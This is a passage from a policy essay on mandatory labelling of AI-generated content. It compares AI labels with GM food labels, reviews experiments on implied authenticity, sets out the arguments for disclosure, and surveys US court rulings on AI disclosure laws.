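A higher threshold can make a label informative again. Suppose that 5 songs in 100 involve no AI, 60 involve some AI help and 35 are fully generated. A label for any use of AI carries 0.29 bits of information. A label for only the fully generated songs carries 0.93, and a notice that distinguishes all three kinds carries 1.19. Developers and record labels that complain about broad notices are therefore right that readers also lose information.

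GM labels may become common on food in the United States, but a widely shared figure makes this seem more certain than it is. *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026) has a headline that its own text does not support. The article reports that the 2018 rule exempted an estimated 70% to 80% of GMOs, which is a share of GM food, not of all food. If a shop sold 1,000 products, of which 400 contained GM ingredients and 300 of those were exempt, ending the exemption would mean that 400 products, or 40%, needed a label. To reach 80%, 800 of the 1,000 products would have to contain GM ingredients.

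The Grocery Manufacturers Association used to give a similar estimate, that 70% to 80% of food eaten in the United States contained GM ingredients. But this included food eaten away from home, and the law exempts restaurants. The law also exempts very small manufacturers, and the department may yet write a new exemption for refined ingredients.

Once most items qualify for a compulsory label, an absence label on the remaining items can give the same information more cheaply. If 95 songs in 100 use AI, a mandate requires 95 notices, while a "human-made" label is needed on only five songs. The absence label is then cheaper overall unless it costs more than 19 times as much per song as the notice. The limit falls to four times if 80% of songs use AI, and at 50% the absence label is cheaper only if it costs less per song than the notice. Proving that no machine was involved costs more than admitting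 that one was, so the absence label saves money only if more than half of songs use AI.

Absence labels also depend less on other people's honesty. Under a mandate, a reader has to infer human authorship from a missing notice, and a few makers who hide their use of AI can ruin that inference:

| Share of items made with AI | Information in a perfect label | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made, if 1 in 20 AI makers hide it | The same, if half of them hide it |
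|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 5% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 17% | 67% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 49% | 90% |

In the bottom row, an unlabelled item is as likely to come from a machine as from a person, even though 95% of makers who use AI obey the rule. A "human-made" mark backed by real checks would avoid this problem. The objection is that this is unfair, because the cost falls on people who go on working as they always have.

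### What readers conclude from a missing label

In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without a warning. They called this the implied truth effect. People seemed to assume that someone had checked the rest. The counterpart for AI labels is implied authenticity, the belief that an unlabelled item must be free of AI.

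Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested whether labelling some AI pictures makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with news photographs and half with AI-made pictures, and asked whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09, and belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019. This spillover was about a fifth of the direct effect, compared with about a third in Pennycook's experiments.

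Most of that small rise may have been justified. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, while belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. If the labels mainly made people trust real photographs, they helped. The experiment was too small to determine with confidence whether the two increases differed.

Other experiments disagree about whether partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants, in which it did. *It Works When It Works* found an overall effect close to zero for political images, and attributed this to two reactions that cancelled out. Seeing labelled AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but the labels also made people more suspicious of everything.

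That second reaction fits the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, where an AI description lowered trust only when people expected a mixture of AI and human writing. Partial labelling shows people that there is a mixture, so it could do more harm to makers who disclose than universal labelling or no labelling would. Unlabelled items could gain or lose, depending on which reaction is stronger.

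Labelling all AI content would not solve the problem either, because readers infer more from a missing label than they should. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran the experiment on generated images that LeeYouk summarises. They showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans 24 news posts, pairing both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated pictures. Some participants saw no labels, some saw every AI picture labelled correctly, and some saw a third of the posts labelled wrongly.

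With labels, people correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims that came with an AI picture, compared with 82.1% without labels. But they were worse at rejecting false claims that came with a genuine photograph. Overall, people in the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A missing label usually did mean that the picture was not made with AI, but people also took it as a sign that the caption was true. Putting a new date on an old photograph of a flood is a common way to mislead people, and an AI label would not flag it because the photograph is genuine.

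### False labels on human work

Participants kept relying on the labels even in the group where a third of the labels were wrong, because they had little else to judge by. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at real and generated faces with a correct label, a wrong one or none. Their brain responses did not differ between real and generated faces. Wrong labels triggered a response that the researchers interpret as a second look at the face, but people had reliably recognised these generated faces as artificial in an earlier test, and a convincing fake would give viewers less reason to look again.

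Automatic detection produces the most false labels when AI content is rare. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time for both AI and human songs, and 100 of 1,000 songs are made with AI. It would flag 95 of the AI songs and 45 of the 900 human ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. If half of the songs were made with AI, one flag in 20 would be wrong. A platform that introduces detection while AI songs are rare will therefore do the most harm to human artists at the start, when people are also least used to the labels.

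Meta had a related problem with its "Made with AI" notice, which appeared on real photographs after minor edits. It replaced the notice with a vaguer one, "AI info". Someone could also deliberately get an AI label attached to a genuine video to discredit it. China's rules penalise people who mislabel human work as well as those who remove labels.

Without labels, readers guess whether a book was written by AI. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written, with a share of 35% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for bland writing. Accurate labels could protect human authors from the second kind of accusation, but only if readers believed that unlabelled books were written by humans. The table above shows that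 they have less and less reason to believe this.

### Deceivers who ignore the rule

The most serious objection to AI labelling is that honest makers will label their work and deceivers won't, which will make the deceivers' work more believable. Suppose that, of 100 AI pictures about an election, 90 are jokes and illustrations labelled by their makers and 10 are unlabelled fakes. Using the German figures, belief in the 90 falls by nine points out of 100, and belief in the 10 fakes rises by one or two. Average belief in AI pictures falls, so a study that reported only the average would make the policy look successful, even though the 90 labelled pictures were never meant to fool anyone.

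Labelling more than about 17% of AI pictures at random would reduce total belief in them, assuming the spillover to unlabelled pictures stayed the same. But labels won't be spread at random, so a regulator should want to know what share of the deceptive pictures carry one. On present evidence, labels increase belief in unlabelled pictures only slightly, and possibly not at all, so this spillover is more a reason to worry about coverage than a reason to abandon labels.

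Defenders of labelling have two technical replies. One is the hidden mark that the EU, China and California now require in AI-generated files. Many platforms read C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed record of the tool, the author and the edits to a file. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it when people share the file. Files can therefore lose their records without any intent to deceive, so a missing record proves nothing. If the generator adds a watermark to the pixels, it should survive a screenshot.

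The other reply is that platforms should look for AI content themselves, as Deezer does with songs, instead of relying on uploaders to label it. Detectors search for traces that generators leave. They have difficulty with generators their designers have not seen and with files altered to fool them, so they are likely to catch careless uploaders more often than professional deceivers.

Platforms could also label possible harm instead of AI origin. LeeYouk reports that labels warning of possible harm discouraged people from sharing misleading posts more than labels about AI origin alone did. However, German participants reacted to "Misleading" and "AI-generated" in almost the same way, which suggests that many viewers already treat the origin label as a warning. Harm labels also require someone to judge the claim, which is slow, and Pennycook's implied truth effect came from labels of that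 kind.

His team found that the implied truth effect went away when some of the unflagged headlines carried a "verified" mark, presumably because people no longer took the lack of a flag as approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "human-made" mark might do the same for pictures. California will require new cameras to support provenance data from 2028, which could make such marks common. Photographers with older cameras would then have to explain why their pictures lack one. The flood photograph with the wrong date would still qualify for the mark, because a person took it.

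## Reasons for disclosure that do not depend on consumer interest

Polls, auctions and sales figures measure how much a label matters to the people who see it. Some arguments for disclosure hold even if those people are indifferent. Disclosure can prevent deception, meet an obligation to the public, protect people who are not buying anything, or create a record for regulators and researchers. Each of these arguments is much stronger for some kinds of AI content than for others.

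### Preventing deception

A recording of a politician matters mainly as evidence that the politician said the words, so an undisclosed voice clone misleads voters in a way that unlabelled GM maize, which is still maize, does not mislead shoppers. In early 2024, AI-generated phone calls in a voice like President Biden's encouraged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. California later cited the calls when it defended its own election law, according to the think tank AEI. A voter who tells pollsters that AI makes no difference to her could still lose her vote to such a call, and her answer about her tastes does not give anyone permission to deceive her.

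This argument applies where disclosing the content's origin would contradict its message. A synthetic recording of the president's voice implies that he is speaking, and a testimonial from an invented customer implies that a real person used the wrinkle cream. Disclosing that software is singing a love song would not contradict the song, although some listeners would enjoy it less.

However, the use of AI is a poor indicator of deception. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, point out that a voice impersonator or ordinary photo-editing software can produce the same fake, and that most AI output is harmless. Labels may also be ineffective. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, tested them in a mock Facebook feed and found that small ones had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt in August 2026, argues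 that the EU's AI Act addresses a threat that never really materialised and burdens people who use the tools properly.

The New Hampshire calls show that the threat exists, but not that it is common. The complaint that AI is the wrong target is harder to answer. A legislature could instead require a notice on any realistic fake, however it was made, as Lisinska and Castro recommend for political campaigns. But a campaign always knows whether it used an AI generator, whereas it may sincerely dispute that a clip is deceptive. A rule about AI is therefore easier to follow, though it also covers content that deceives no one. The EU's deepfake rule requires content to meet both tests, so it leaves out cartoons but also fakes that someone edited by hand.

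### A right to know

Defenders of a right to know think that sellers owe the public certain facts, whatever people would pay for them, just as a surgeon must describe the risks of an operation even to a patient who would certainly agree to it. People don't usually make rights pass a cost-benefit test, so Sunstein's reply that such labels may cost more than they are worth doesn't quite answer this argument. Convergence Analysis, a research group, compares AI labels with nutrition panels, lists of drug side effects and safety instructions for machinery. But those labels help people use a product safely, which a credit saying that AI wrote a melody does not.

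The right also has no obvious limit. If listeners have a right to know that AI generated a voice, they might also have a right to know that software corrected the singer's pitch, or that a ghostwriter wrote the lyrics. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, raised this problem in a 2014 case about meat labels. He wrote that some consumers might want to know the politics of a firm's owners, or whether a doctor has ever performed an abortion, so an interest in informing people can't by itself justify a compulsory notice. In November 2026 another federal appeals judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

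One answer is that the right covers only facts that contradict what people reasonably assume, and only when the seller profits from the assumption. Most listeners probably assume that a person is singing, but few assume that nobody corrected her pitch. Researchers can measure such assumptions, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng did with people's favourite pictures. But under this limit, the right would oddly weaken as AI spread. Now that half of new Steam games carry an AI notice, players have less reason to assume that people made everything in a game. The limit also makes the right hard to distinguish from the argument about deception, except that the seller misleads people by staying silent instead of lying.

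A weaker right could require sellers to answer honestly when someone asks whether AI made something. It would cover only facts that somebody wants and would place little burden on sellers, but it wouldn't justify printing a notice on every copy.

### People who are not buying

AI songs can reduce human musicians' income even if listeners do not care whether a song is AI-generated. Most streaming services divide a pool of money among rights holders roughly in proportion to plays. If a service pays out $100 million and AI songs take 5% of the plays, human musicians lose about $5 million.

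A label can help those musicians only if somebody acts on it. They would recover $500,000 if it moved a tenth of the AI plays to human songs, but nothing if every listener were indifferent. The money would also be a transfer from one group of producers to another, as was much of the money in the sugar market. Making AI companies pay for the music they train on would support artists more directly.

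Playlist editors, radio stations and prize juries also read labels, as does Spotify's recommendation software. A service could use labels to pay AI tracks at a lower rate. Musicians could therefore gain from disclosure even if no listener ever opened the credits.

Suppose fake AI calls keep 1,000 supporters of one candidate at home, and she loses by 600 votes. The whole district gets a representative it would not have chosen, including people who never received a call and don't care about AI. The caller will not label the fake, but under a disclosure rule the missing label would be a simple breach that prosecutors and platforms could act on without having to prove what the caller intended.

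Adults' indifference is also a poor guide to what children want. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, describes a British government consultation on life online. At seven events for young people, compulsory labelling of AI-generated content was the most consistent practical demand, although the researchers had not put AI on the agenda. By comparison, few Americans mentioned GM ingredients unprompted.

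The government's response promises lessons about deepfakes, among other measures, but does not mention labelling. Seven events are not a representative sample, and a ten-year-old may not understand what "AI-generated" implies about a video, so lessons could well do more good than labels. But lessons in spotting fakes become less useful as fakes improve, which is a reason to have both.

Disclosure also helps third parties who will rely on the record later. Pictures and articles end up in newspaper archives, encyclopaedias, court files and the training data of future AI models. A reader who doesn't mind an AI picture of a flood has no reason to think about a historian in 2060. Suppose an archive takes in 1,000 news pictures, of which AI made 300. If 80% of those still carry a machine-readable mark, the archivist can set aside 240, which reduces the AI share of the remaining pictures to about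 8%. The 60 unmarked AI pictures may include the most deliberate fakes, so the marks would make the archive more reliable overall, but a missing mark wouldn't prove that a picture was real.

### Records that shoppers never read

Regulators, researchers and journalists can use a disclosure even if every shopper ignores it. In 2000, American food companies recalled hundreds of products after StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells. The EU's rules on tracing GM crops exist partly so that authorities can withdraw a product if a risk emerges. Likewise, counts of Steam games that disclose AI use are just as useful if players skip the notice.

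California's AB 2013 applies the same reasoning to companies that build AI. Since January 2026, they have had to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, when they collected it and whether it contains copyrighted material. Few chatbot users will read one. But MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a court brief in which researchers and two nonprofits argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its data. They say undisclosed data can conceal personal information or copyrighted and illegal material.

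*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosures under rules of this kind are too thin to provide the protections that lawmakers hint at, and that the means of checking their accuracy are lacking, a problem it also finds in American nutrition labels. OpenAI's summary seems to support the first complaint, since it sorts the data into broad groups such as public material and material from partners. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on one of her drawings may get only a source and a range of dates to check. Still, a published summary, even if it is false, gives a regulator a statement to test against the company's files.

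Accountability is a better argument for records than for visible labels. A register, a form or a hidden mark would provide it and avoid most of the label penalty. Hidden marks have a drawback, though, because they also stay in text that people use honestly. Many people objected in 2026 when Anthropic began watermarking the text its Claude models write, and Masnick thinks the company went further than EU law appears to require. Someone who had Claude tidy up a job application could reasonably worry that an employer would find the mark.

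### The case against a general mandate

In a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Lisinska and Castro identify three harms that policymakers hope labels will reduce, and argue that labels address none of them. A picture that copies a protected work infringes copyright whether a person or a machine made it. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. People spread false stories, whoever wrote them, because they share them without checking.

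They would rather enforce existing copyright law, extend laws against revenge pornography to fakes, and make political campaigns disclose seriously deceptive media, whether or not it was made with AI. For everything else, they recommend voluntary provenance records on both human and AI content. They reason that marking safe content is less risky than labelling harmful content, because viewers may believe a harmful fake if its label is removed, while removing a mark of authenticity from a genuine photograph does little harm.

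In *In Transparency We Trust?*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) warn that visible labels may do nothing about harm that has already happened. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University warns states against mandates that the technology cannot meet, since they create only an illusion of safety, and recommends specific laws to help victims of deepfakes.

This argument is convincing on sexual deepfakes and copyright. It goes too far on disinformation, because the German experiment found that labels reduce belief in the pictures that carry them. It also does little for people whose complaint is not about abuse. Copyright enforcement does not help a subscriber who wants her money to go to human singers, and voluntary marks will cover only the musicians who choose to use them. The targeted rule that Lisinska and Castro propose for political campaigns also resembles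 laws that American courts have been striking down.

### Compulsory labels and free speech in American courts

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a compulsory label makes a business speak. Judges choose among three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe:

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
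|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial notices about what a business sells | A reasonable link to its purpose, and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Political and other non-commercial speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |

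The most lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. They might still have owed court costs, and many readers would not have known the difference. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact.

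Vermont's label for milk from cows treated with the hormone rBST fared much worse in court. The label was a blue dot, and the shop sign explaining it included the FDA's finding of no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont blocked the rule by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Vermont had offered no reason beyond "consumer curiosity", which was not enough to justify compelling even an accurate statement.

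Judge Leval, dissenting in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy*, accused the majority of ignoring the evidence. The trial judge had found that Vermonters worried about their own health, the cows' health and the survival of small farms, and that they thought the hormone unnatural. Leval argued that FDA approval did not settle the health question, citing a government audit which found that serious risks emerged after approval for 102 of the 198 drugs the agency approved between 1976 and 1985. He also cited a survey in which 86% of respondents preferred milk from untreated cows before reading the shop sign and 73% did afterwards. The drop supports the idea that officials can correct a false alarm by printing the regulator's view beside the label.

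Leval correctly predicted that the decision would apply only where a state's sole reason for requiring disclosure was consumer curiosity. The same court adopted his reading in 2009, when it upheld New York City's rule on calorie counts in restaurants. In 2015 a federal judge refused to block Vermont's GM label because the state had this time cited health, the environment and religious practice.

In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington accepted a wider range of reasons. Meat packers had challenged a rule requiring labels to state where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The court held that the *Zauderer* test can cover notices that do not correct a deception. It accepted the government's interest because origin labels had a long history, shoppers wanted them, and they could help during an outbreak of food poisoning. Judge Kavanaugh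 agreed with the result but relied on the government's traditional interest in supporting American farmers against foreign competitors.

A state that defended an AI label only by citing polls would have a weak case, even if the polls showed overwhelming consumer interest. Low stated interest would not necessarily defeat a label meant to prevent fraud or protect public health.

The law has since become less predictable. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a notice that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Courts later ruled against cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate on the same ground, because scientists dispute the risks. By this reasoning, a plain statement that AI made a song is easier to defend than a warning that it may mislead people, although warnings seem to discourage sharing more effectively.

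### Rulings on AI laws

Election laws that require a disclaimer on AI content have done badly in court, while a law on training data has survived so far:

| Law | What it required | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive digital media that could harm a candidate; satire allowed with a disclaimer | Struck down, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | No deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down, January 2026 |
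| Montana's campaign law | A disclaimer on negative political ads with AI content | Blocked for one political committee and its coordinator, September 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | In force; appeal heard November 2026 |

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But it struck down AB 2839 because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate, ignored those that helped one, and went further than necessary. The court also rejected the compulsory disclaimer, which would have filled a phone's screen, according to AEI. The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He preferred to let other people answer a fake with their own speech, but there would be little time to do so if the fake appeared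 the night before the vote.

The reasoning in the Hawaii decision was similar. Hawaii's law covered reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The judge held that the disclaimer would alter the speakers' message and that Hawaii had not shown that existing laws were inadequate, as Acts Social reports. The Montana order protects only the former legislator Dan Bartel and the committee whose advertising he coordinates (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

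The Montana ruling is the most difficult one for Lisinska and Castro's proposed rule. The rule is narrower than the California and Hawaii laws because it would bind only campaigns that knowingly spread deceptive material, but the Montana judge protected a political committee's own advertisements. A state might do better to require a small notice on every realistic fake of a candidate, whether flattering or not. That would remove the objection that the law favours some viewpoints over others, though it would still face strict scrutiny.

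The dispute over AB 2013 matters to labels because it could change the legal tests for required disclosures. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, but he chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*. He repeated that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough to justify a required disclosure, and he left open the possibility that California would lose after both sides produced more evidence.

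xAI wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to notices that prevent deception in advertising, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, a GM label or an AI credit on a song would face a harder test in California and other western states, because neither usually corrects a false claim. The court had not ruled by late November. That month it did let California make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, while it paused duties to report indirect emissions and climate risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A rule that asks a studio whether it used AI itself looks more like the part that survived.

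New York's law on synthetic performers would be an obvious test. It covers ordinary advertisements, so strict scrutiny is unlikely. But it requires disclosure even when nobody is misled, and *Amestoy* is a precedent in New York, so the state would need a reason beyond consumer curiosity, such as protecting performers' jobs. By contrast, a rule that makes lawyers disclose AI use in their briefs is generally not subject to First Amendment review, because courts already dictate much of what a brief contains (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

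The EU's treaties, by contrast, commit it to promoting consumers' right to information. The preamble to its 2003 regulation on GM food justifies labels partly by citing surveys in which large majorities had asked for them. The AI Act's preamble instead cites the need to prevent deception and protect trust in the information that people share. Bonk (2026), in *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2*, quotes a description of the labels as a matter of "democracy protection" as well as customer protection. The Act's lighter duty for satire partly addresses the American judge's worry about jokes.

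### Which content each reason covers

| Content | Deception | Right to know | Effects on others | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfakes | Strong | Adds little | Strong: elections | Strong: who made and paid for it |
| News | Strong for invented scenes; weak for checked text | Moderate | Strong: the common record | Strong |
| Advertisements | Strong for fake customers or results | Weak | Some: performers' work | Moderate |
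| Songs | Strong for a cloned singer; weaker for an invented one | Moderate | Some: musicians' income | Useful for royalties |
| Game art | Weak | Weak, and fading | Some: artists' work | Mostly statistics |
| Edited text | None, unless AI added claims | Weak | Slight | Slight |

Disclosure rules for political deepfakes have the strongest justification in principle, but they have fared worst in American courts. In news, the case for disclosure depends on what the AI did. An invented photograph of a riot deceives readers about the event, but a summary that an editor has checked against the original does not, and the editor is answerable for mistakes.

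Songs with invented singers are the hardest to classify. "Walk My Walk" did not imitate a particular person, and a love song makes no factual claim, so it passes the test of adding the origin to the message. But its credited artist, Breaking Rust, had a public identity, and a fan who wrote to the singer or hoped for a concert would have been deceived in the ordinary sense. A notice on the artist's profile would prevent that and could help a streaming service decide how to divide royalties.

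Whether AI-generated content in an advertisement deceives viewers depends on what it shows. A generated customer who praises a diet pill misleads them about whether the pill worked for anyone, but a generated beach behind a real car doesn't mislead them about the car. Game art rarely deceives anyone, because players know that a dragon is invented whether a person or an AI drew it. The case for labelling game art rests on artists' livelihoods and on the players who ask for a label.

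The case for disclosure is weakest when AI has only edited the text. If it only corrected the grammar of a letter, the author still means every sentence and can answer for it. A notice would only tell the reader about a tool, and writers use too many tools to disclose them all.
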